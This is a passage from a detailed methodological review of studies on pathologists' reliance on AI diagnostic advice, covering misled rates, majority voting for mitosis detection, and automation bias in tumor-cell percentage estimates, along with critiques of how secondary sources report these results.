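It could mean that pathologists accept wrong advice as readily as right advice. The experiment didn't test this because it included no wrong advice, but Kiani's results count against it. When the model contradicted a pathologist's unaided answer, the pathologist switched to the model's answer in about 76% of cases if the model was right and about 32% if it was wrong. Both figures are calculated from the estimates in the table, but the gap stays wide across the whole interval for the odds ratio (69 to 79% when the model was right and 21 to 38% when it was wrong).

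The result could also mean that pathologists ignore what they are told about an algorithm's accuracy. This is closer to what Meyer and colleagues tested, but they compared an algorithm with a stated accuracy rate to one without. To test whether the rate matters, they needed to show some participants a high rate and others a low one. People who see no rate may well assume a decent one, so stating one may give them little reason to change their behavior. There was also little room for improvement above 92%, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two conditions had the same effect.

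Other research also casts doubt on this second meaning, at least for people in general. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on a system if they had heard from the researchers that it was more accurate, or had seen this for themselves.

The abstract of the earlier version of Meyer's paper doesn't contain the phrase. It concludes only that AI can significantly influence pathologists and that general beliefs about AI could be major predictors of reliance, which fits the data much better.

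But *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) repeats the stronger wording, citing the experiment as showing that pathologists were willing to trust AI regardless of its accuracy. A reader would naturally take this to mean that Meyer's team had tested better and worse algorithms, or right and wrong advice, and found that pathologists trusted them equally. The review lists this among the limitations of AI, where it reads as a warning about automation bias. The warning may be justified, but Kiani's experiment would have been a better source for it.

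Syrnioti, Polónia and colleagues (2024) are more careful in *Human–machine interaction in computational cancer pathology*. They report that reliance was associated more with general beliefs about AI's usefulness than with the information provided, and they cite a different study as evidence that wrong output can lead pathologists to change a correct reading.

### General beliefs about AI as a predictor

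In Meyer's experiment, participants who thought AI was useful in general relied more on the advice, but their ratings of the particular tool did not predict their reliance on it. This may be because they had seen only eight recommendations from the tool, which is little to base a rating on, whereas they had probably formed their views on AI over years.

If the pattern holds in practice, a hospital could not expect its pathologists to become appropriately careful just by telling them about a product's strengths and weaknesses. Someone enthusiastic about AI might rely too much on a poor tool, and a skeptic might ignore a good one. (Whether explanations of individual suggestions help is a separate matter.)

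However, the finding is a correlation, and the sample makes it harder to interpret. According to CAP Today, the researchers recruited participants through an open Facebook group and did not verify their credentials, so some may not have been pathologists or students. People who volunteer for a survey about AI may also have stronger opinions about it than their colleagues. Students might both like AI more and accept advice more readily because they know less, which would produce a correlation even if beliefs had no effect. These problems cast little doubt on the basic result that correct advice improved accuracy, but they limit how much the experiment can show about practicing pathologists.

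Surveys of pathologists' trust in AI are a poor substitute for observing their behavior. In *A quantitative study of pathologists’ perceptions towards artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostic system*, a 2025 survey, 54.5% said they trusted AI's results, and 83.9% said they would consult the AI's result and re-examine the case if it conflicted with their own diagnosis. Kiani's pathologists could re-examine a slide before answering, but they still gave the wrong diagnosis in 43% of readings with wrong advice. They may have looked again and come to agree with the model, which a survey answer about re-examining would not reveal. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, likewise cautions that clinicians' reliance on a system can change independently of the confidence they report.

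### Trust and wrong advice in the same experiment

Meyer's result does not show whether people with a high opinion of AI are also easier to mislead. That seems likely, but they might accept more correct advice without accepting more incorrect advice, for instance if they study the suggestions more closely than skeptics do.

Suppose a trusting pathologist defers to the software in 80% of the disagreements where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong, while a wary colleague defers in 50% and 10%. The trusting pathologist would look better in an experiment like Meyer's, where all the advice is right, but worse in one where all the advice is wrong. In real work, the trusting pathologist would make fewer errors than the wary one only if the software was right in more than half of their disagreements with it. Researchers therefore need to vary both trust and the correctness of the advice,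 and to measure how often the same people follow right and wrong advice.

Kiani's model gave both right and wrong advice, but the team did not vary how much the pathologists trusted it. Meyer's team varied the information meant to affect reliance on the advice, but not whether the advice was right.

An experiment with chest X-rays came closer. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a post by the researchers, describes how they gave physicians accurate or inaccurate advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human. Physicians were susceptible to inaccurate advice under either label. The label is an indirect way to change trust, since people may trust both sources equally, but the design lets researchers compare how the label affects responses to accurate and inaccurate advice.

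No pathology experiment since then appears to have varied both. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* stated in 2025 that no known study had thoroughly examined whether pathologists can keep their independent judgment or detect false predictions. That gives Kiani's results too little credit, but it is fair about trust. Guo and colleagues compared only readings with and without the model. Rosbach and colleagues included wrong advice but studied time pressure, experience and confidence instead of trust.

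A study of breast cancer suggests that skill may also matter. In *Examination of Pathologist–AI Interactions and Their Impact on Pathologist Accuracy*, Shamshoian and colleagues had 20 pathologists score 200 cases for HER2, a protein that helps determine treatment. The pathologists differed widely in how often they overrode the model, and those who were more accurate without it also made better overrides. An experiment on trust would therefore need to measure each pathologist's unaided accuracy, because a lack of skill could otherwise be mistaken for too much trust.

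## 2023 to 2024: Mitosis detection and the majority vote of several pathologists

If pathologists differ in how well they override a model, a hospital could have several of them read each image and follow the majority. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority voting of doctors improves appropriateness of AI reliance in pathology*, tested this on the search for mitotic figures. Their model made natural errors, and every participant read the same images with and without it, so the results include a misled rate for single pathologists and for groups.

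### 88 dividing cells in 48 images

The 32 participants came from ten medical centers in the United States, but 18 of them worked at the same center, according to a preprint by Gu and colleagues. Twelve were specialists in diseases of the nervous system, six were general pathologists and ten were residents (doctors in training). The other four were medical students, who had a 45-minute lesson first.

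They searched 48 images of meningiomas, which are tumors of the membranes around the brain. Each image showed a square of tissue 0.4 millimeters wide with up to six mitotic figures, and there were 88 in all. The selection was unusually rich in mitotic figures. *Enhancing mitosis quantification and detection in meningiomas with computational digital pathology* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a companion study that used the same images, reports that about 89% of the area of the two source slides contained no mitotic figures. In routine work, a pathologist would look at far more tissue without any, where every box the software draws is a false positive.

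The reference labels were more reliable than those for the dog tumors in Marzahl's experiment. Two residents marked the images independently and a specialist made the final decision. All three could also consult an antibody stain that highlights dividing cells, while the participants saw only the ordinary stain.

Participants worked unaided between February and April 2023 and with the model in July and August, after a three-month washout period. The team also rotated and flipped the images to make them harder to recognize. But after the first session, each participant received a personal report showing where their marks differed from the reference, which they could view for two weeks. Anyone who remembered the corrections would have done better the second time even without a model. Gu and colleagues concede that they can't rule out this learning effect, which would make correct advice look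 more helpful than it was and wrong advice less harmful.

### What participants did with the model

The model was a neural network that drew a box around each suspected mitotic figure. At its standard setting, it had a precision of 0.961 (the share of its boxes that contained a real figure) and a recall of 0.841 (the share of real figures that it boxed). For the 88 real figures, these rates mean that it found 74, missed 14 and drew three false boxes.

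Participants could change this mix with a sensitivity slider. Higher settings added boxes around less likely cells, which produced more false boxes and fewer misses. Of the 29 participants whose results the team analyzed, 15 chose the highest setting for most images and ten chose the medium one. The highest setting makes sense for someone who wants the software to find candidates and expects to reject the bad ones. Because so many participants chose it, many saw more than three false boxes. They knew nothing about the model's accuracy, but they saw an on-screen warning to rely on their own judgment.

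Participants could also switch the boxes off. The team excluded three who left them off for nearly all images, so the results apply only to pathologists who choose to use such a model. Another eight had the boxes visible less than a quarter of the time and turned them on briefly for each image. Gu and colleagues compare this habit to designs that force people to think before they rely on advice, though these eight worked that way without being told to.

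Participants could right-click a box to open a card with four kinds of explanation: a heat map, scores for the model's confidence, a chart of the likely stage of cell division, and ten similar cells from a labeled collection. They opened the card for only 14.5% of the suggestions, and 14 of the 29 participants never opened one. They looked at an opened card for about four seconds on average, which is hardly enough time to compare ten cells. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the time pressure of pathology work, but the extra click may also have discouraged people. The experiment therefore shows little about whether explanations help people who read them.

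### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Gu and colleagues took their two measures from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Relative AI reliance is the share of correctable errors that correct advice did correct. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first judgments that people kept in the face of wrong advice. With R for right and W for wrong, and the letters in the order first judgment, advice, final judgment,

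$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{n_{WRR}}{n_{WRR}+n_{WRW}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{n_{RWR}}{n_{RWR}+n_{RWW}} = 1-\text{misled rate}$$

In the invented experiment with 100 cases, relative AI reliance is 12 out of 20 and relative self-reliance is 9 out of 15, so both are 60%. A pathologist who accepted every suggestion would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, which is why Schemmer and colleagues report them as a pair. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) still lists the pair among the main ways to assess reliance, but notes that little research has examined how valid such measures are across fields.

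For single readers with the model, relative AI reliance was 0.779 and relative self-reliance was 0.735, so the misled rate was 26.5% (95% interval about 20 to 34%). This is a little below the estimated 32% for Kiani's liver pathologists and 35% for Guo's lung pathologists, and far below the 72% for planted false figures. Schemmer's own participants, online workers who judged whether hotel reviews were fake, had a misled rate of 28% when they saw advice without explanations. However, half of the advice they received was wrong, and they did little better than chance on their own.

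Gu and colleagues report a single rate for commission and omission errors together, so we can't tell from their result whether false boxes do more harm than missing ones, as they did in Marzahl's experiment. Ordinary lapses between the two sessions raise the misled rate, while the feedback after the first session probably lowered it, but we don't know by how much in either case. Lapses can also raise relative AI reliance, because a reader who made a careless false mark in spring and did not repeat it in summer counts as having followed correct advice, even though that advice was only the absence of a box.

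### How the team assembled the votes

After the second session, the team formed groups, which never met, by drawing an odd number of participants at random, from three to 27, and kept every mark that more than half of a group's members had made. They repeated this 100 times for each group size. For the two reliance measures, they drew groups only from the 25 participants who mostly used the same sensitivity setting. To get each group's first judgment, they applied the same majority rule to its members' unaided marks.

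| Measure | One reader with the model | Vote of three with the model | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.779 | 0.852 | 7.3 | 9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.735 | 0.964 | 22.9 | 31% |
| Precision | 0.824 | 0.902 | 7.8 | 9% |
| Recall | 0.817 | 0.843 | 2.6 | 3% |

The 9% and 31% increases that Gu and colleagues report for the reliance measures are relative, but their "approximately 8%" for precision is in percentage points. The second row is equivalent to a fall in the misled rate from 26.5% to 3.6%.

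With three readers, the reliance measures improved significantly but precision did not (p = 0.715). Precision improved significantly with five, seven or nine readers, while recall did not improve significantly at any of these group sizes. The abstract's statement that the approach "resulted in better precision and recall" is therefore too strong for groups of three.

The statistics for the groups also look more certain than they are. The 100 groups of each size all came from the same 25 or 29 pathologists, so they overlap heavily. Drawing more groups would narrow the intervals without adding any pathologists. The interval for the relative self-reliance of three readers, 0.959 to 0.970, is therefore a poor guide to how well the votes of other pathologists would do.

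### Why a vote removes some errors and not others

Suppose a wrong suggestion misleads each reader with probability $q$, and the readers judge independently. A vote of three goes wrong if the suggestion misleads all three or exactly two of them:

$$q^3+3q^2(1-q)$$

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for the accuracy of a three-person vote. The table applies the same reasoning to groups of three and nine. Its second and fourth rows use the rates at which Gu's single readers were misled and at which Marzahl's planted false figures misled readers.

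| Chance of misleading one reader | Vote of three misled | Vote of nine misled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 26.5% | 17% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 72% | 81% | 92% |

A majority vote reduces errors when a wrong suggestion misleads fewer than half of readers, but increases them when it misleads more than half. The average share of readers misled can hide this difference. If 80 of 100 wrong suggestions were unconvincing and misled 10% of readers, while the other 20 were convincing and misled 90%, a single reader would be misled 26% of the time, almost exactly as in Gu's experiment. A vote of three would still be misled about 22% of the time, and a vote of nine about 20%, because the convincing suggestions would mislead most of the voters almost every time.

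In the real data, the rate fell to 3.6%, well below the 17% in the table. Independent mistakes cancelling out would explain only about 9 of the 23 percentage points. The rest of the drop probably comes from a change in which cases count. A group can be misled only where its unaided majority was right, and cells that most people get right tend to be easy. Suppose the model misses a faint mitotic figure that only one of three readers found unaided. If that reader then drops it, the single-reader misled rate rises. The figure is still missing from the group's count, but this doesn't raise the group's misled rate because most of its readers had already missed the figure unaided.

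Relative AI reliance fits this explanation. It is measured on cells that the unaided majority got wrong. These should be harder than average, so groups should do worse on them than the formula predicts. If three readers each independently accepted a correction 77.9% of the time, the majority would accept it 87.5% of the time. The observed rate for groups was 85.2%.

### Errors that most readers shared

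To see whether participants made the same mistakes, Gu and colleagues counted how many of the 29 had marked each of the 88 real figures and each of 91 false ones marked by at least two people. False boxes made participants more likely to agree on a false mark, as automation bias would predict. But most of these boxes misled no more than half of the participants, so a majority vote of a large group would have rejected them.

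A majority of the pathologists did accept a few false boxes, and a vote would have kept those errors. It is encouraging that such cases were rare, but their frequency depends on the model and on the sensitivity slider. A high sensitivity setting adds boxes around cells with low model scores, and pathologists may find many of these easy to reject. A model with fewer but more convincing false boxes could have higher precision and still cause more errors that a majority vote would keep.

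Mitotic figures that most readers overlook are a larger problem. In the companion study, 41 pathologists and residents searched the same images without a model, and only 64 of the 88 real figures were marked by more than half of them. A majority vote of the whole group would miss the other 24, even if a minority had marked them. With the model's help, recall rose to about 0.85 for groups of five and stayed there for larger groups. The vote therefore still missed about 13 figures, close to the 14 that the model missed at its standard setting, though they may not be the same ones.

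### How much voting adds with and without a model

The companion study also helps separate the effects of voting and the model. The table converts average precision and recall into approximate counts for the 48 images. The rows without the model come from the 41 readers in the companion study, who were not exactly the same people as the 29 in the other rows.

| Who marked the cells | Real figures found (of 88) | False marks |
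|---|---|---|
| One reader | 59 | 20 |
| Vote of three | 62 | 7 |
| One reader with the model | 72 | 15 |
| Vote of three with the model | 74 | 8 |
| Model alone, standard setting | 74 | 3 |

The majority vote removed many false marks whether or not the pathologists had used a model, and precision was almost the same with the model (0.902) as without it (0.897). Most of the false marks it removed were therefore probably ordinary human errors, not the result of automation bias. The model mainly helped the pathologists find about a dozen more real mitotic figures.

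The vote didn't make any individual pathologist more careful about wrong advice, because each had already been misled or not before the computer counted the votes. The title's claim about more appropriate reliance is therefore true of the combined result but not of the pathologists' behavior.

The last row is awkward for the whole approach, because on these images three pathologists with the model did no better than the model alone. Even nine had a precision of 0.934, below the model's 0.961. However, the comparison favors the model. In the companion study, the team trained a model of the same design on part of its own meningioma annotations, from the same hospital and scanner, and such models often do worse on images from elsewhere. On those images, it would matter more that pathologists can reject the model's suggestions. It is uncertain whether a majority vote would still protect against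 its mistakes, since a model that errs more often might also make more errors that a majority accepts.

### Three readers who never talked to each other

A participant took about 23 minutes for the 48 images with the model and 25 minutes without it. A vote of three therefore takes about 70 minutes of pathologists' time, and a vote of five, the smallest that significantly improved precision, takes nearly two hours. Gu and colleagues call their time estimates a bare minimum because they leave out the delays of coordinating several people. Across all group sizes, groups that spent more time had somewhat better precision (correlation 0.39) but hardly better recall (0.14).

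They suggest using three experts where the readers and the model are confident, and larger groups where the model is unsure or people often err. This would save time, but a convincing false box with a high confidence score would go to only three experts. Adding readers wouldn't help much with such a box anyway, as the 72% row shows.

A majority vote needs fewer readers if the third is called only when the first two disagree. This gives the same result as having all three vote, and if each reader is right 80% of the time and they err independently, it takes 2.3 readers per case on average. In the method Berger and colleagues use, a person and the model classify each case separately, and a second person decides only if they disagree. If the model is also right 80% of the time, this takes an average of 1.3 human readers per case.

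In six existing datasets, this method was more accurate than a vote of three people and needed 28 to 44% fewer human decisions, but the model alone was even more accurate in every dataset. The data included photographs of possible skin cancers but no pathology slides. The software can't mislead the first reader, who never sees its answer. But if the reader and the model make the same mistake, nobody reviews the case, so the method works best when they tend to make mistakes on different cases. It would also be cumbersome for mitotic figures, because a second pathologist might have to settle dozens of disputed cells on one slide.

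Pathologists who want a second opinion on a difficult case would normally discuss it, and Gu's experiment doesn't show how such a discussion would go. One of them might change the others' minds by pointing out that a boxed cell is dying rather than dividing, which can't happen when votes are simply counted. But Berger and colleagues warn that early opinions can sway later ones and lock a group into a wrong answer. If the first pathologist to speak has accepted a false box, the others may have to disagree with both a colleague and the software. Chiang, Lu and colleagues, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, note that groups do not always use AI assistance appropriately, and propose adding an artificial participant that argues against the group. Gu and colleagues list anonymity as an advantage of voting because it reduces social pressure, but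 they acknowledge that a vote can't easily resolve cells on which readers are evenly split.

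## Tumor-cell percentages, 2024 to 2026: how often correct estimates were overturned

Gu's team could score every mark as right or wrong, but scoring a percentage estimate requires a criterion for what counts as correct. Rosbach and colleagues took theirs from genetic testing, where a laboratory needs to know whether a sample meets a minimum tumor-cell percentage.

### Why a laboratory needs the percentage

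A genetic test usually starts with DNA from a whole piece of tissue, including its normal cells. If a quarter of the cells are tumor cells, and each carries a mutation in one of its two copies of a gene, only one copy in eight has the mutation. With 10% tumor cells, only one copy in twenty has it. *Adequately defining tumor cell proportion in tissue samples for molecular testing* (2016) warns that this dilution can cause false negatives, in which the test misses a mutation.

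Cells contribute roughly the same amount of DNA whatever their size, so the tumor-cell percentage is based on the number of cells, not the area they cover. If 100 tumor cells lie among 400 immune cells and each tumor cell covers five times the area of an immune cell, tumor cells make up 20% of the total by number but 56% by area. Rice reports in CAP Today that 28% of 57 laboratories were using area instead.

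Rosbach's team used a limit of 25% tumor cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. Other tests have different limits, and the more sensitive ones can find a mutation in a sample with few tumor cells.

An overestimate is dangerous when the sample is below the test's limit. If the laboratory runs the test and finds no mutation, the doctors may conclude that the tumor has none, when the sample had too little tumor DNA to tell, and may choose the wrong treatment. Underestimating a sample that has enough tumor cells is usually less serious. *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis* mentions an unnecessary repeat biopsy as a possible result. An estimate of 80% for a sample at 60% doesn't affect whether the laboratory can run the test, although it could matter for other purposes, such as measuring how much cancer remains after chemotherapy.

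Pathologists make these mistakes even without software. In *The estimation of tumor cell percentage for molecular testing by pathologists* (2014), they judged samples with too few tumor cells to be sufficient in 27 of 72 readings (38%). In the study of smear slides, observers agreed least on fields with mixed cell types and borderline percentages. For one field with a true value of 11 to 20%, one observer chose 0 to 10% and two others chose 21 to 50%.

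### One experiment, three papers

Rosbach's team analyzed a single online experiment in three papers. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports how many estimates were overturned. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) covers cases in which the software shared an expert's mistake. The 2026 paper repeats the counts and adds an analysis of anchoring, in which a number someone has already seen pulls their later estimate toward it.

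The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician staff member. More than half had over 15 years of experience. All were unpaid volunteers from the team's professional network, and the team verified their roles, which Meyer's team had not done. Before starting, they practiced on three images and had to define the tumor-cell percentage to show they understood the task.

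They then estimated the percentage in 20 image patches, first unaided and, two weeks later, with the software's estimate on the screen. In each round, they did ten of the patches under a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still enter an answer after the countdown ended. The team randomized the order of the two sets of ten and whether the timed or untimed half came first. Everyone did the unaided round first, so practice could account for part of any improvement.

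The patches came from three public datasets, two of breast cancer and one of bowel cancer. People had already labeled the individual cells, and at least one expert pathologist had checked the labels, so the team could calculate the true percentage of tumor cells in each patch.

### A detector outside its training data

The software's errors arose naturally from its model. The team trained a neural network to find cells and sort them into tumor and non-tumor, then calculated the percentage from its counts. They trained it on only one of the breast cancer datasets, and at least 15 of the 20 patches came from the other two. Differences in staining, scanning and tissue type often make such a model less accurate on new images. This one detected cells very accurately on about half the patches and made substantial errors on the rest, sometimes overestimating the percentage and sometimes underestimating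 it.

Something similar might happen if a hospital bought software trained on another hospital's slides. However, the team balanced the two sets of patches so that each included both overestimates and underestimates. The mix of right and wrong advice therefore depended on their selection as well as the model, and with a different 20 patches the experts could have received much better or worse advice.

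In the assisted round, the screen showed the patch, which participants could enlarge, and the software's percentage. Two small pictures beside it showed the tumor cell and the non-tumor cell that the model had classified with the most confidence. Participants could also move a slider to put a colored dot on every cell the model had detected, rust red for tumor cells and teal for the others.

The percentage was easier to check with the dots than without them. An expert who saw teal dots on obvious tumor cells, or large groups of cells with no dots, would know that the software's estimate was off and in which direction, but would still have had to count cells to work out by how much. The two example cells were less useful for this, because a model's most confident detections can look convincing even on a patch where it got many other cells wrong.

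The 2026 paper describes the experiment as the first systematic study of automation bias in pathology. That claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier studies of Marzahl's planted labels and Kiani's liver assistant. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* itself cites the planted labels as evidence of automation bias. However, the experiment does appear to be the first in pathology to examine the bias in a continuous estimate.

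### The average error fell

The team measured accuracy as the average distance between an expert's estimate and the true percentage.

| | Unaided | With the software | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the timer | 13.55 points | 11.74 points | 1.81 points |
| With the timer | 15.29 points | 12.23 points | 3.06 points |

Over both halves, the average error fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points, a statistically significant improvement (F(1, 108) = 8.32, p < 0.01). The gain was larger under the timer, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46).

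The 108 in the test result is odd because it is the number one would get by treating the 112 averages (28 people in four conditions) as coming from 112 different people. People who estimate well alone probably also estimate well with help, so a test comparing each person with themselves would most likely have found a clearer effect. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though practice may explain some of it.

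The software's estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's unaided estimate in 297 cases and farther from it in 234. The software could still lower the average error, because combining two imperfect estimates often cancels part of the error in each.

### 67 estimates that crossed the line

To count overturned judgments, Rosbach and colleagues called an estimate correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In a negative consultation, the expert's unaided estimate was correct, but the software's estimate and the expert's assisted estimate were both incorrect.

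Twenty-eight experts each assessed 20 patches with the software's advice, giving 560 assisted estimates. In 67 of these, the expert crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the software's estimate. This changed 29 estimates from wrong to right, which counts as a positive consultation, and 38 from right to wrong. By this measure, the advice did more harm than good, although it made the estimates more accurate on average.

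The two results are compatible because every percentage point of error contributes equally to the average, while a reversal depends only on which side of the cutoff an estimate falls. In the invented example below, the expert settles halfway between the unaided estimate and the software's, close to what the participants did on average.

| True value | Unaided | Software | Assisted | Error before and after | Side of the 25% line |
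|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 72% | 61% | 20, then 9 points | Right, then right |
| 45% | 65% | 41% | 53% | 20, then 8 points | Right, then right |
| 20% | 22% | 36% | 29% | 2, then 9 points | Right, then wrong |

The average error falls from 14 points to 8.7, but the number of estimates on the correct side of the testing threshold also falls, from three to two. The large improvements are on patches where the laboratory would have run the test anyway. The only change that would affect whether the laboratory runs the test is a fairly small error on a patch near the threshold.

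Still, the net loss of nine is weak evidence that the software made the experts' classifications worse. If each of the 67 reversals had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 38 to 29 would occur about a third of the time. The count also leaves out experts who changed their classification by moving away from the software's estimate. Some would have corrected a mistake despite wrong advice, and others would have abandoned a correct classification that the software supported. The papers don't report either number, so the total change in correct classifications could be larger or smaller than nine.

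They also do not report how many of the 38 were overestimates. This matters for judging the harm, since overestimates can cause a mutation to be missed, while underestimates more often lead to a second biopsy.

The number of correct estimates also depends on the criterion. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach and colleagues called an estimate correct if it was within five points of the truth. Only 203 of the 560 assisted estimates met that standard. Another 172 were off by between five and 12 points, and 185 by more than 12. An estimate of 90% for a patch at 60% is badly wrong by this stricter criterion but correct by the 25% criterion. A cutoff of 10 or 20% would also change the counts, because different patches would be close to it.

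### What the 7% measures

The papers report an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560, or 6.8%). This is the share of all assisted estimates that were negative consultations, not the misled rate.

The misled rate must be higher than 7%. It could be as low as 6.8% only if the software had given wrong advice on all 20 patches and every expert had been right about all of them unaided. But in each of the 29 positive consultations, the advice was right and the expert's unaided estimate was wrong.

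None of the three papers reports how often incorrect suggestions overturned correct estimates. The data that Rosbach and colleagues published with the 2026 paper should be enough to calculate this rate, because they include the participants' recorded answers and details of each patch. The rate is the 38 overturned estimates divided by the number of cases in which the expert was right unaided and the software was wrong.

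Even without those files, the study design sets a lower limit on the misled rate. Everyone saw the same software estimate for a given patch, so each patch with advice on the wrong side contributed exactly 28 cases of wrong advice. The table shows this limit for different numbers of such patches, assuming that every expert was right about them unaided. Any unaided mistakes would make the rate higher.

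| Patches with advice on the wrong side | Cases with wrong advice | Misled rate, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 68% |
| 4 | 112 | 34% |
| 6 | 168 | 23% |
| 8 | 224 | 17% |
| 10 | 280 | 14% |

The detector was very accurate on about half the patches, so it was probably misleading on ten at most, which would make the misled rate at least 14%. The rate could be much higher. In Kiani's liver experiment, pathologists lost an estimated 38 right answers after wrong advice. Those were only 4.3% of all 880 readings, but the misled rate was about 32%.

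The denominator also affects how willing the experts seem to follow contradictory advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that participants did so in "only 67 cases" and conclude that pathologists were largely unwilling to. But they compare the 67 with all 560 estimates, and in many of those the expert and the software were probably already on the same side of the line, so there was no contradiction. The papers don't say how many disagreements there were. If there were 100, experts switched in 67% of them, which would count strongly against the team's conclusion. If there were 300, they switched in about 22%, which would not.

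The team also points out that 7% lies within the 6 to 11% that Goddard found for other kinds of doctors. The figures are of the same type, since Friedman and Berner also counted switches as a share of all cases. But the match doesn't justify the 2026 paper's inference that automation bias is fairly robust across clinical settings, because the 7% depends on which patches the team chose. If the team had chosen 20 patches with true values above 70%, the experts would hardly ever have crossed the 25% line, and the figure would have been near zero even if they treated advice the same way. With more borderline patches, it could have been well above 11%.

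### Reversals that might have happened anyway

Each expert estimated each patch unaided only once, so the experiment doesn't show how much their estimates would have changed without advice. Near the 25% line, even small changes can look like automation bias.

Suppose an expert's repeated estimates of a patch average 22%, which is also the true value, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The expert would be on the right side of the cutoff about 65% of the time. In two independent unaided readings, the first would be right and the second wrong about 23% of the time (0.65 × 0.35), or about six reversals among 28 such experts. If the software had suggested 35% for this patch, the team's method would record all six as negative consultations, even if nobody had looked at the suggestion. For a patch at 60%, the same variation would almost never move an estimate across the cutoff.

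A third reading, also unaided, would have measured this variation directly. A rougher correction is to take the patches where the software was on the wrong side, count the experts who moved from wrong to right against the advice, and subtract that number from 38. Random variation should produce about as many changes in both directions, so the difference would estimate how many reversals the advice caused. Practice would complicate this a little by adding some changes from wrong to right.

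Random variation may not be the whole explanation. In the 38 negative consultations, the published average error of the assisted estimates was 23.6 points, about twice the average for all assisted estimates. Small fluctuations around the line would mostly have produced smaller errors, such as an estimate of 28% for a patch at 22%, whereas an error of 24 points on that patch means an estimate of 46%. Some experts made errors that large unaided, so this is only suggestive, but it fits better with the software pulling estimates far in the wrong direction. The average error was higher still under the timer, although the number of negative consultations was the same with and without it (19 each).

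### A mammography experiment with much larger numbers

The mammography experiment with planted errors that Sánchez reviews seems to show a far stronger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to standard categories of suspicion with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which helped to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers chose the right category 80, 81 and 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20, 25 and 46% of the time when it was wrong. The lower figures can't be compared with Rosbach's 7%, because they measure accuracy on the images with wrong advice, while the 7% measures overturned answers among all images. The experiment doesn't give a misled rate either, because the radiologists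 never read the images unaided and nobody knows how many of their wrong answers replaced right ones. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the researchers acknowledged the lack of unaided readings as a limitation. Some of the 12 images may have been harder, though the drop is so large that difficulty alone is an unlikely explanation. Sánchez cautions that the figures can't be applied directly to practice, partly because the readings had no consequences for patients.

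### The 7% does not represent patients

*Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (Casu, 2026), published in the trade magazine *The Pathologist* in April 2026, misreports Rosbach's result. It quotes a report as describing the 7% as "a figure that represents real patients receiving wrong answers", but doesn't make clear which report. The phrase doesn't appear in any of Rosbach's three papers.

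The participants estimated percentages on a website, using archived images from public datasets and without the clinical information they would normally have, and no results went to patients. The 38 negative consultations involved at most 18 different patches, because the 29 positive ones must have involved at least two patches with right advice. Estimating how many patients such errors would affect requires knowing how often real samples lie near a test's limit, how often the software in use puts them on the wrong side, and how often someone notices before the test result reaches a doctor.

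Casu, the chief medical officer of a company that makes AI software for pathology, also writes that pathologists abandoned a correct conclusion in 7 out of every 100 cases in which they had initially reached one. The figure is actually 7 out of every 100 assisted estimates, including those in which the pathologist started out wrong. The rate would be higher among initially correct estimates, and higher still among those for which the software was wrong. The article therefore understates how often wrong advice overturned a correct estimate, although it exaggerates what the experiment shows about harm to patients.

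## Tumor-cell percentages, 2024 to 2026: time pressure, agreement and confidence

In Rosbach's experiment, wrong advice overturned a correct estimate (a "negative consultation") in 19 of 280 assisted estimates, both with and without the ten-second timer. The team still concluded that time pressure makes automation bias worse, because under the timer the errors were larger and the experts relied more on the software's number.

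### Ten seconds per patch

Rosbach and colleagues calculated the minimum time needed to enter an answer, including mouse movements, keystrokes and thought, as about seven seconds. People in a pilot test found that too short, so the team set the timer to ten seconds, the fastest pilot participant's average time per patch. A bar at the top of the page shrank and turned from mint to pink as time passed. The blur at 7.5 seconds hid both the tissue and the software's output, so experts could not compare the two after that.

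The pressure was probably mild. The timer raised the average unaided error by only 1.7 points, with p = 0.045 in a one-sided test for worsening. A two-sided test would give about 0.09. In the assisted round, the experts' average confidence was 3.65 out of 5 without the timer and 3.63 with it.

### Were the timed errors really larger?

The equal counts are weak evidence that the timer had no effect, because there were only 38 negative consultations. The 95% interval for the share that fell in the timed half runs from about a third to two thirds, so the result is compatible with a timer that halved or doubled the number of overturned estimates.

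The overturned estimates missed the true percentage by 27.79 points on average with the timer (standard deviation 20.71) and by 19.42 without it (standard deviation 17.37). With 19 cases on each side, the difference and its standard error are

$$27.79-19.42=8.37, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{20.71^2}{19}+\frac{17.37^2}{19}}\approx 6.2$$

The 95% interval runs from about −4 to 21 points, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. These figures make the evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because they treat the 38 cases as independent. There were only 28 experts and at most 18 patches, so some experts and patches must appear more than once.

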